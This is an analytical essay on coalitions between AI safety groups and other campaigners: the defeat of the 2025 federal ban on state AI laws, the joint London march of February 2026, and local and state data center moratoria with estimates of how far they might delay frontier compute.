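Their clearest contribution was LawAI's analysis. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noticed that the compromise exempted state child-safety and likeness laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. This condition came at the end of the sentence, after a comma, which suggested that it applied to every type of law on the list. Nearly all of the burden of the ELVIS Act falls on AI companies, because the act was written to restrict copying voices with AI. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their exemption. Even if a court disagreed, companies could spend years suing states over the question.

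The ban's supporters thought this was a misreading. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new wording as a few specific examples of laws that were already exempt. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI moratorium dies on the vine* (2025) was more cautious, observing that the clause had created new legal uncertainty. That uncertainty was enough for the opponents, since Blackburn had given up a popular position in exchange for exemptions she now couldn't be sure of getting.

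By Monday, ARI had called the condition a loophole, a coalition of more than 130 organisations had made the same point, and Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee had quoted LawAI in a collection of statements against the deal. Davis had also told Bannon that the compromise was "worse than the original", though this doesn't prove that Davis had read LawAI's analysis.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups a lot of credit and says that Blackburn might not have changed course without their coalition-building. But it calls the outcome a victory for anti-technology groups more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a ban that exempted laws protecting children and artists, and backed out only when she learned that it might not exempt them. Transformer thinks the ban would probably have passed if it had covered only laws against extreme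 risks, such as SB 1047.

Without the AI safety groups, the governors, attorneys general, unions and parents would still have objected, and Hawley would still have had his own reasons for wanting the ban gone. Consumer lawyers would probably have found the loophole eventually. But the vote came less than a day and a half after LawAI published, and Cruz said that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, so a slower response could have been too late. Most plausibly, the AI safety groups helped by quickly supplying a precise argument to partners who had the political power to use it. The AI safety groups would almost certainly have lost without these partners, who could have won on their own, though with worse odds.

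No public figure exists for what the AI safety groups spent on the campaign. Joining the alliance also meant fighting mostly on other people's issues. Mowshowitz noted that the opponents who mattered almost never mentioned catastrophic risk. There were exceptions, such as Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. But senators heard a great deal about children, musicians and states' rights, and very little about losing control of AI. The AI safety groups won the vote without winning support for their own concern, so they could expect little help the next time it was the only one at stake.

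### Why blocking needs less agreement

Partners who want to stop a proposal need to agree only that it is worse than the status quo. Their reasons can differ or even conflict. For example, a parent who wants age checks on chatbots and a privacy campaigner who opposes them can both prefer that states stay free to decide. To pass a law, the partners have to agree on a text that each of them prefers to having no law.

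The difference grows quickly with the number of partners. If five groups would each accept half of the AI laws Congress might write, and their preferences were unrelated, only one law in 32 would suit all five. Real preferences overlap more, but every group that joins still narrows the choice of text, whereas in a campaign to block something, a new member adds another reason to vote no.

Congress's rules add to the imbalance. The opponents of the state-law ban needed four Republican votes in the Senate, while supporters of a national AI safety law would normally need 60 votes there, a majority in the House and the president's signature. The opponents were also lucky that Republicans had attached the ban to Trump's budget, because Democrats were going to vote against the whole package anyway, including some who might otherwise have sided with the industry. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent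 Democrats had helped to defeat SB 1047 a year earlier.

Mowshowitz concludes from this that someone who opposes a bad bill can fairly list all of its faults, including ones that matter more to others, but someone who proposes a bill should give the real reasons for it. A reader took the opposite lesson from the episode, arguing in the comments that to pass something good, you should add whatever other groups want and build a giant coalition. The side that wanted to override state laws adopted that approach, so the later history of preemption is a test of it.

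The populists were less successful when they sought a new rule themselves. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures asked Trump to have powerful AI models tested. Many people in Washington thought an executive order was certain, but Trump decided not to sign it after technology billionaires objected, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Soon afterwards he signed an order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary.

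### How the compromise nearly split the alliance

The Blackburn–Cruz compromise offered concessions to two groups in the alliance against the state-law ban so that they would leave it. Child-safety campaigners and musicians would keep their state laws, but laws on frontier AI got no exemption. This tactic suited the ban because its opponents had separate grievances, and Cruz could remove one grievance at a time without giving up most of what the industry wanted.

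Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) reported that earlier that week Blackburn had privately sent Cruz a plan for a two-year pause with exemptions for existing state AI laws, lawsuits over injuries and children's online safety. The exemption for existing laws would probably not have covered New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed. An AI safety group that relied on Blackburn in late June was relying on a senator willing to accept less than the group needed.

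The exemption failed partly because Cruz offered it to a senator and not to the groups it was meant to satisfy. Common Sense Media, the largest child-safety group in the fight, complained that the senators had written the new text "without our input" and urged the Senate to reject it. The text's flaws were also serious enough that other members of the alliance exposed them within hours. An exemption without those flaws, agreed with the campaigners in advance, might well have succeeded.

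Child-safety campaigners also bore most of the damage afterwards. The alliance's victory put their main project, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), at risk, while the AI safety groups lost nothing comparable. Blackburn had promoted KOSA for years and had accepted the compromise partly in the hope that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, would advance it. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's reversal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA and had damaged trust in both chambers. However, KOSA already faced resistance from House Republicans, and Blackburn promised to keep working with Cruz.

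### The offers of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws by circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it did not become law. On December 11, Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Neither the proposal nor the order offered opponents of preemption much, so there was little to divide them.

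The next offer was aimed at AI safety groups themselves. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

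Three Democrats, including Trahan, put their names to the draft, but the AI safety groups refused the offer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI's president called preemption a "generational mistake" and that ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought that it didn't justify overriding the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats also opposed the draft. The safety groups' refusal is the best evidence of some loyalty within the alliance, because the draft addressed their main concern and left many of their partners' laws alone. They may also simply have thought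 the terms poor, since three years is a long freeze for anyone who expects very powerful AI within two.

Within a week, the White House offered the other partners KOSA, the NO FAKES Act (which deals with AI copies of a person's voice or likeness) and a federal age-verification requirement in exchange for a three-year block on state AI laws. Cruz had tried to satisfy the same concerns about children and artists in 2025, but with an exemption instead of new federal law. Blackburn, the senator who had ended the first ban, led the work on the text (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

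The proposal also had a drawback for those making it, because free-speech groups objected to the online-safety bills. Digital-rights campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed the state-law ban alongside child-safety groups, but the two sides had opposite interests in a package containing age checks. The advice to add whatever other groups want has the same drawback, because each addition can bring in one partner and drive away another.

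In September the bargaining returned to frontier AI. Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate majority leader John Thune were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. These terms, which Stan took from a Reuters report, were closer to what AI safety groups want than anything else on offer. Cantwell, who had co-sponsored the 2025 amendment, publicly raised concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

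Obernolte and Trahan have a narrower bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect minors, laws on companies and people who use AI, or laws that apply to everyone. The bill therefore exempts most of what the other partners care about, but it would override the kind of state law that AI safety groups have worked for and put federal rules in its place. This is close to the narrow ban that Transformer predicted would pass.

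On November 19, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. This would remove most of the AI safety groups' reason to oppose the bill and much of the industry's reason to want it. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which strengthens Trahan's position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

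By the start of December 2026, 17 months after the July 2025 victory, Congress had still passed no law overriding the states on AI. States used the time to write more AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. But the federal government can weaken state laws without a vote in Congress. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important requirements on safety and testing. The alliance had defeated a clause in a bill, but the threat of litigation against one state gave its members no shared vote to organise around.

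## The joint protest march in London, February 2026

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK, which campaigns against extinction risk, marched in London with groups that mostly oppose the harm AI does now. A march is a minimal alliance in that it needs no legal text and ends the same day. But the partners form one crowd, and passers-by hear all the speeches and chants as a single message. The opponents of the state-law ban rarely had to appear together, because each could lobby senators in its own words.

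### Two groups, two demands

PauseAI UK is the British branch of an international AI safety group founded in 2023. It wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers know how to make powerful systems safe. Its main partner, Pull the Plug, was founded at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. In February, Pull the Plug complained on its website about lost jobs, unpaid copying of artists' work, discrimination and teenagers confiding in chatbots. It also mentioned, in one sentence, experts' fear that AI might go rogue.

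Several smaller groups joined them. Assemble campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, as Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reported.

The partners had no joint demand. On its sign-up page, PauseAI called on the chief executive of every AI company to support a pause "in principle" by saying publicly that they would stop if every other developer stopped too and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were complying. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said that he would support such a pause, so the main targets were OpenAI and Anthropic. Pull the Plug addressed its demand to the British government. Its *Let People Control AI* calls for publicly funded citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

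Either group could get what it wanted without helping the other. An illustrator whose pictures a company has copied gains nothing if OpenAI endorses a conditional pause, and a citizens' assembly might decide that frontier development should continue. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." That conclusion is too vague to be a shared demand, so the march barely counts as a temporary alliance.

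### Keeping the brands apart

Before the march, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said online that he had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but had kept the two brands clearly distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay on the risks of future AI. PauseAI had its own sign-up page and its own demand. When 24 people had signed up, the page was titled "March Against the Machines", a name Pull the Plug also used. A version with 92 sign-ups was titled "AI Safety March", although the other name still appeared further down.

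This arrangement let each group collect its own supporters' contact details, and neither had to defend the other's policy. That mattered because some of Miller's readers disliked Pull the Plug's proposal for binding citizens' assemblies. One predicted that they would be a disaster, given how wrong much of the public had been about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that assemblies are small, get in-depth briefings from experts, and usually arrive at reasonable policies.

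Because the groups shared a stage and a crowd, their separate brands did little to control what people heard on the day. The brands also did not stop people from attributing one group's demand to everyone. PauseAI (2026) announced that "the marchers" had called on chief executives to back a pause, whereas Real Media wrote that a coalition of groups was calling for citizens' assemblies.

### How many people came

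Transformer estimated that 300 people were present at the peak. Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including an assembly in a church hall afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 at the opening rally. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalled "thousands", which no other account supports. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

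It is unclear how many of the marchers came because of PauseAI. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its own work, estimates that the two groups brought equal numbers. One participant, going partly by online sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. By these estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 of the 300 marchers, more than in the previous summer but far fewer than the headline figure. The review says that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubles about every seven months, but it seems to count everyone at the joint march, so some of that growth would come from Pull the Plug's supporters.

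### What the marchers objected to

The most detailed complaint came from a first-time protester who believes that AI companies are close to building a system that will kill everyone. The protester liked PauseAI's messages, which appeared on about half of the placards, but found most of the speeches disappointing. One speaker attacked monopolies, and another objected to data centers running on nuclear power. Someone unconnected with the organisers handed out leaflets against designer babies, and one chant told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. The protester heard extinction mentioned a few times but felt that the march was mostly a general left-wing protest against large technology companies. They might attend another PauseAI event, but probably not one held with a group they disliked.

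Other accounts support much of this. Transformer reports that one speaker, an academic who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, "hardly touched on AI", and that many marchers were worried about data centers and water. Evans describes boos at the mention of nuclear power. But Evans, who found the whole event ridiculous and had no reason to favour either group, also recalls the crowd enthusiastically joining a student's chant that "Big AI" would kill everyone.

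Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, writing that the speakers and organisers had exaggerated AI's power and talked too much about doom, which made for "the worst possible popular front". That one marcher heard too little about extinction and another too much suggests that neither partner had taken over the event, though it may still have put off supporters of both.

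Marchers also meant different things by "pause". The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause", but meant enough time for the public to decide what kind of AI it wanted. The volunteer listed worries about nature, jobs, warfare and corporate power, never mentioned human extinction, and thought the march's message closely matched Extinction Rebellion's three demands. PauseAI wants a global halt that lasts until developers can show that their systems are safe. A year of public consultation might satisfy the volunteer but would give PauseAI almost nothing it wants. In Critch's terms, "pause" had become a conflationary word, although PauseAI had defined it carefully on its page.

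The assembly in the church hall showed how little a mixed group may agree on. At the first-time protester's table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported one proposal that all its members could agree on: letting people hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction at the top of a long list.

### Whether a broad message hides the argument

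Before the march, a commenter replying to Miller online raised a more fundamental objection. The commenter argued that any policy that would substantially reduce the danger is drastic, such as a ban on private individuals owning more than eight of the chips used for AI, or an international pause negotiated with China. In the commenter's view, governments will consider such measures only if the people involved have a roughly accurate picture of the situation. They need to understand the basic case for slowing down, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone.

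The commenter had found this picture difficult to convey because listeners, including people at AI companies, tend to imagine a much better version of today's chatbots instead of something that could outmanoeuvre them. Talking about present harms brings their attention back to today's chatbots, so a coalition that talks mostly about those harms may grow but fail to convey the argument that would justify the policy. The commenter would have felt differently if an effective and politically feasible policy already existed and lacked only a large enough coalition.

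Because of that condition, the objection applies to some alliances and not to others. The campaign against the state-law ban met the second half of the condition, because the opponents needed votes and senators could cast them without understanding superintelligence. A treaty to halt frontier development is the kind of drastic measure the commenter had in mind. PauseAI's immediate demand in London falls between the two. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged extreme risks from AI, so a crowd that understood the argument poorly could still pressure them. The same crowd would be much less useful for defending a treaty once the treaty's drawbacks became clear.

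Lurken, one of the organisers, told Transformer that both sides had good points and that campaigners could discuss present harms and unlikely but very serious future ones without setting them against each other. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to the first-time protester that the march was for the public, journalists and politicians, most of whom had hardly thought about superintelligence. The volunteer thought the message had lost little, and that people who already felt AI was taking away their control over their lives could readily come to worry about extinction.

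*One year of PauseAI UK* makes a similar case. It treats job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on one spectrum and calls the more familiar risks "a good stepping stone" towards the worst one. It also argues that putting the main demand in the group's name protects that demand from distortion. The name did keep the demand visible, but the Extinction Rebellion volunteer's use of "pause" suggests that people could adopt the word without its intended meaning. The stepping-stone idea is plausible, but accounts of a single afternoon can't show whether anyone who came because of data centers later began to worry about extinction.

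PauseAI's members did respond to one complaint. They argued in the UK group's chat for days after the march about whether to use the word "techbro", and those against it seem to have won.

The organisers of a march in San Francisco on July 11, 2026 handled the problem differently. They expected people with many different concerns, but the march had a single demand, that the head of every major AI company commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), the writer Robin Sloan joined because of that demand and would have stayed away from a march with the diffuse message "AI BAD". PauseAI had asked for nearly the same thing in London, but there it was one group's demand among several. Sloan's reaction is weak evidence because it is only one person's, but a single demand for the whole march seems a better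 safeguard than separate brands, if the partners will accept it.

### After the march

The two groups do not seem to have organised another march together. By late 2026 they were holding separate events in London two weeks apart. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the attendance for both.

| Date | Organisers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
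| February 28, 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds |

Pull the Plug kept the name "March Against the Machines" for its December event and invited any organisation concerned about AI, but its new partners were closer to its own politics. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered marchers a choice of climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, but the only option for AI safety was "other". Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) announced that group's support, and 35 people opposing a planned data center in north Devon came by coach. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) reported that a Pull the Plug organiser called AI "extractive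 capitalism at its worst". There is no sign that the two groups quarrelled, but after cooperating for a day they went back to the allies and messages that suited them.

The clearest benefit of the joint march was press coverage. PauseAI UK's review lists articles in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal, a good result for a march of 300 people. The PauseAI volunteer thought there would have been more coverage if the march had not coincided with the war with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The coverage didn't always help the extinction argument; Evans's article in The Spectator presented the marchers as miserable people afraid of robots.

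PauseAI's large increase in membership came more than six months after the march and had other causes. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller said that the group had grown fairly steadily until then, and that the extinction warning had suddenly made its message "click". The march may have helped worried people find PauseAI, but the surge came from the extinction argument, which some attendees thought the march had obscured. PauseAI's own rally in November was more than three times the size of the joint march.

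The march does not seem to have solved PauseAI UK's money problems. The group costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global had agreed to fund it only until the end of June 2026. In June, a few weeks after publishing its review and an appeal for donations, PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000.

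## Data center moratoria: a coalition that could slow frontier compute

PauseAI's march asked the heads of AI companies to stop voluntarily. People who live near a proposed data center appeal to a planning board, a city council or a governor, who can refuse a permit without the company's agreement. The neighbors' demand also suits AI safety groups better than the artists' did, because it restricts frontier compute instead of data. If complaints about electricity bills and noise could hold back the largest training runs, an alliance with the neighbors would give AI safety groups a limit on compute that they can't get alone.

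### Local opposition and the November ballot

In Howell Township, Michigan, hundreds of people came to one planning meeting, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township imposed a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that companies canceled more than 25 data center projects, representing over $50 billion in spending, after local opposition in 2025. About 40% of the projects that met local opposition were canceled.

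Opposition then grew quickly. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), the tracking project Data Center Watch found that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That was about as many projects as in all of 2025. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

The objections to data centers are mostly practical. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. Trapnell doesn't list extinction, but Brookings calls data centers a proxy for wider worries about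 AI and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Forty went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others, including the city of Piqua, banned all data centers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and one Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the other measures were only advisory.

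Measures like these reach the ballot mainly where people are already angry about data centers, so their losses in 40 of 41 votes probably overstate national opposition. But voters nationally are hostile to data centers too. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

### State and national moratoria

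New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year halt on new permits for large data centers, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The halt would have covered sites with a peak load of more than 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* notes that requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were in the state grid's queue.

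The order doesn't stop every project in that queue. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) quotes a member of the governor's staff who expected it to affect projects that still need discretionary permits. New York is pausing to set better terms for building, and Hochul did not present the order as a way to limit AI. Her press release, reposted as WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, promises a framework through which towns can obtain millions of dollars from new development.

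Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

The pause in Texas mattered more, because the state has far more large AI sites, but it lasted only eight weeks. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had signed a 20-year tax break for data centers in 2015, faced a difficult re-election. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits until other agencies had reviewed the projects' effects. Two advocacy groups soon identified 35 permitting actions the regulator had taken since the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). Some had gone through an automated filing system. The regulator then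 suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper.

Abbott lost the election on November 3, and by November 16 the regulator was issuing permits again. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of the first went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX wants to build. The grid operator had not yet published its review findings. During the campaign, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election, and had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections for residents.

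In Congress, the main proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would ban data center construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation." At the press conference, Sanders spoke about jobs, privacy and "our very survival as human beings", so AI safety is at least one of his motives. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported before the midterm elections that the bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate and 14 Democratic supporters in the House. One experienced forecaster put its chance of passing at "less than zero".

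### Which data centers train frontier models

For AI safety groups, which projects opponents stop matters more than how many. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute, and only a few places have enough. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research by a group that tracks AI hardware, reports that 86 sites hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. Since August 2024, only six sites have held the record for computing capacity: two in Tennessee and one each in Nebraska, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio. The current record-holder is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that by July 2026 Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

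The record doubles about every seven months, and Epoch expects the next record holders to be in Texas, Iowa and Louisiana. New York has never had a record holder, so a moratorium there can stop a lot of construction without affecting any of the sites most likely to train the next frontier model. A few governments, such as those of Tennessee and Texas, could affect frontier training much more than hundreds of towns could, including most of the communities that voted in November.

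Piqua is an exception. Meta plans a data center there that would use up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the 25-megawatt limit in Ohio's bans. Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. If the ban holds, Meta may lose a site large enough for frontier training. But Meta's Prometheus data center, elsewhere in Ohio, is already running, and the Piqua ban doesn't affect it.

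Moratoria with thresholds such as 50 megawatts still cover giant data centers. The small ones they exempt are of little use for the largest training runs. The exemption would become a bigger loophole if developers learned to split a training run among many small sites. Epoch AI lists training across more clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling.

The more important exemption is for projects that already have their permits. Stanciuc names two under construction in Texas: Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6,400 megawatts, which will mostly serve Anthropic. Companies can take a large site from empty land to operation in a little under two years, so refusing a permit at the end of 2026 would mostly reduce the compute added in 2028. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027, the data centers for it probably already exist or are under construction.

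### Where blocked projects go

A developer that one town turns away can try another. The usual example is a project in Matthews, North Carolina, but the evidence that it relocated is thin. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that the Matthews site was 120 acres and the later one, in Stokes County, is 1,800, and questioned whether the second project replaced the first. If it did, opposition in Matthews led to a proposal on 15 times as much land.

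Developers can also build abroad. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates will have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. The 2028 figure is nearly twice the July 2026 projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI also lists large sites in Malaysia and Portugal. But OpenAI announced the Emirates project in May 2025, before most of the American opposition, so it is evidence that frontier compute can go abroad, but not that protesters have driven it there. For AI safety groups, moving compute abroad might be worse than no change, because a foreign government would control the building and the power supply.

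Electricity limits how quickly a project can move. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that the power grid is becoming the biggest constraint on AI in the United States. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, finds that shortages of power and other constraints delay more projects than moratoria do. Scarce power can make local opposition more effective, because a developer that loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. But it also means that some of the projects opponents stopped would have been late anyway, or would never have found enough power.

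### How long a delay to expect

A short calculation shows how much the losses might matter. Suppose that compute grows by a factor g every year, and that opposition removes a fraction s of it. Developers then have only (1 − s) times as much as they would have had, and they reach any given level of compute later by

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The upper part measures how much ground developers have to make up, and the lower part how fast they make it up.

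Suppose compute doubles every year (g = 2) and opposition removes 10% of it (s = 0.1). The delay is then 0.105/0.693 = 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. If four-fifths of the lost compute relocates immediately, s falls to 0.02 and the delay falls to about eleven days. These inputs are invented, but published figures can replace most of them.

One set comes from Goldman Sachs. In October 2026 it cut its forecast for US data center capacity at the end of 2027 by 5 gigawatts, to 90, and raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64 (Eastmoney, *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈*, 2026). Goldman expected political opposition to have little effect in the near term, so opposition may explain only a small part of the cut. If it explains the whole cut, s is 5/95, or 5.3%, and g is 90/64, or 1.41. The 95 gigawatts that Goldman had first expected for the end of 2027 would then arrive about eight weeks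 late, which matches the invented example only by coincidence.

According to Stanciuc, Goldman also estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to build in the United States. In a much harsher case, all of these states stop all new construction, and 45% of a year's new compute never appears. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, new compute makes up 1.6/2.6, or 62%, of the total at the end of the year, so losing 45% of it means losing 28% of the total. The delay is then about four months. This overestimates the worldwide delay because it treats all new compute as American and ignores projects that already have permits.

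| Case | g | s | Delay if nothing relocates | Delay if four-fifths relocates at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2 | 10% | 8 weeks | 11 days |
| Goldman's cut, if opposition caused all of it | 1.41 | 5.3% | 8 weeks | 11 days |
| States with 45% of planned US capacity halt a year's construction | 2.6 | 28% | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Nobody has measured how much compute relocates, so four-fifths is a guess in every row. The formula also assumes that opposition removes a share of compute once and that growth then continues at the old rate. A permanent restriction would delay growth more. If opponents stopped a quarter of the new compute every year, annual growth would fall from 2.6 to 2.2 times, and compute would reach the level otherwise expected after three years more than seven months late. The delay would keep growing for as long as the restriction lasted.

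A short pause might do less than the table suggests. Paresh Dave of Wired, whom Understanding AI cites, found that many factories that supply data centers with servers and electrical equipment face almost no opposition. They can keep producing during a pause, and developers can install the stockpiled equipment once permits resume. This is a version of the overhang that Barnett described in the dispute about artists. The eight-week pause in Texas was probably too short to cause an overhang or to slow anyone down much.

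Frontier training also need not shrink in proportion to a company's total compute, because companies use their chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and can choose which to cut when chips are short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that training runs could keep growing at their usual pace even if a company's total compute grew more slowly. A moratorium might therefore make chatbots more expensive before it delayed a frontier model. Companies are also getting more from the compute they have. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times, and some of that extra growth would presumably continue if construction stopped.

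The industry has kept growing despite the opposition. *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, cites a late-November Goldman note that found US data center capacity had risen by nearly 30% since the start of the year. Goldman thought another 52 gigawatts could open in 2028, although policy changes after the midterm elections might reduce its forecasts. Today's moratoria can still affect the sites that would open in 2028, so opposition may matter more than it has so far. On present evidence, though, it is more likely to delay frontier compute by weeks than by years.

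### Where the partners' aims differ

Neighbors who oppose a data center get what they want when the developer withdraws. Howell's residents had no further reason to attend meetings once the project was gone, and they are no worse off if it reappears in another state. For an AI safety group, moving the project only delays it a little. The two groups share only what Sabatier called a secondary belief, in this case that the project should be blocked, and the neighbors can drop that belief once the project is stopped.

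A developer can also win over neighbors without moving, by paying for its own power plant, building quieter cooling or giving the town money for schools. "It is not that I hate data centers," Hinojosa told CNN after the election. The rules Hinojosa wants for Texas would end developers' subsidies, make developers prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and give communities a say in where the sites go. These demands are reasonable, but a company with enough money could meet all of them and train the same model.

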